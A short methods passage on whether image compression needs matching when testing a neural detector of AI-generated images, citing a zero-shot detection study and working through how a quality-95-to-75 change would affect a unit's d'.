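Perceptual matching is also enough if tests show that the network is insensitive to the cues that remain. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* reports a simple test of this kind, which found no significant difference between the detector's results on collections with compressed real photographs and its results on collections where all the pictures were uncompressed. But the collections differed in other ways, which could have masked an effect of compression.

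Saving the same pictures at two compression qualities gives a cleaner test for a single unit. If going from quality 95 to 75 changes the unit's average response by 0.02, and its responses have a standard deviation of 0.8, a complete mismatch in compression would add only about 0.025 to its d'. The experimenter could then leave compression unmatched for that unit and those pictures.
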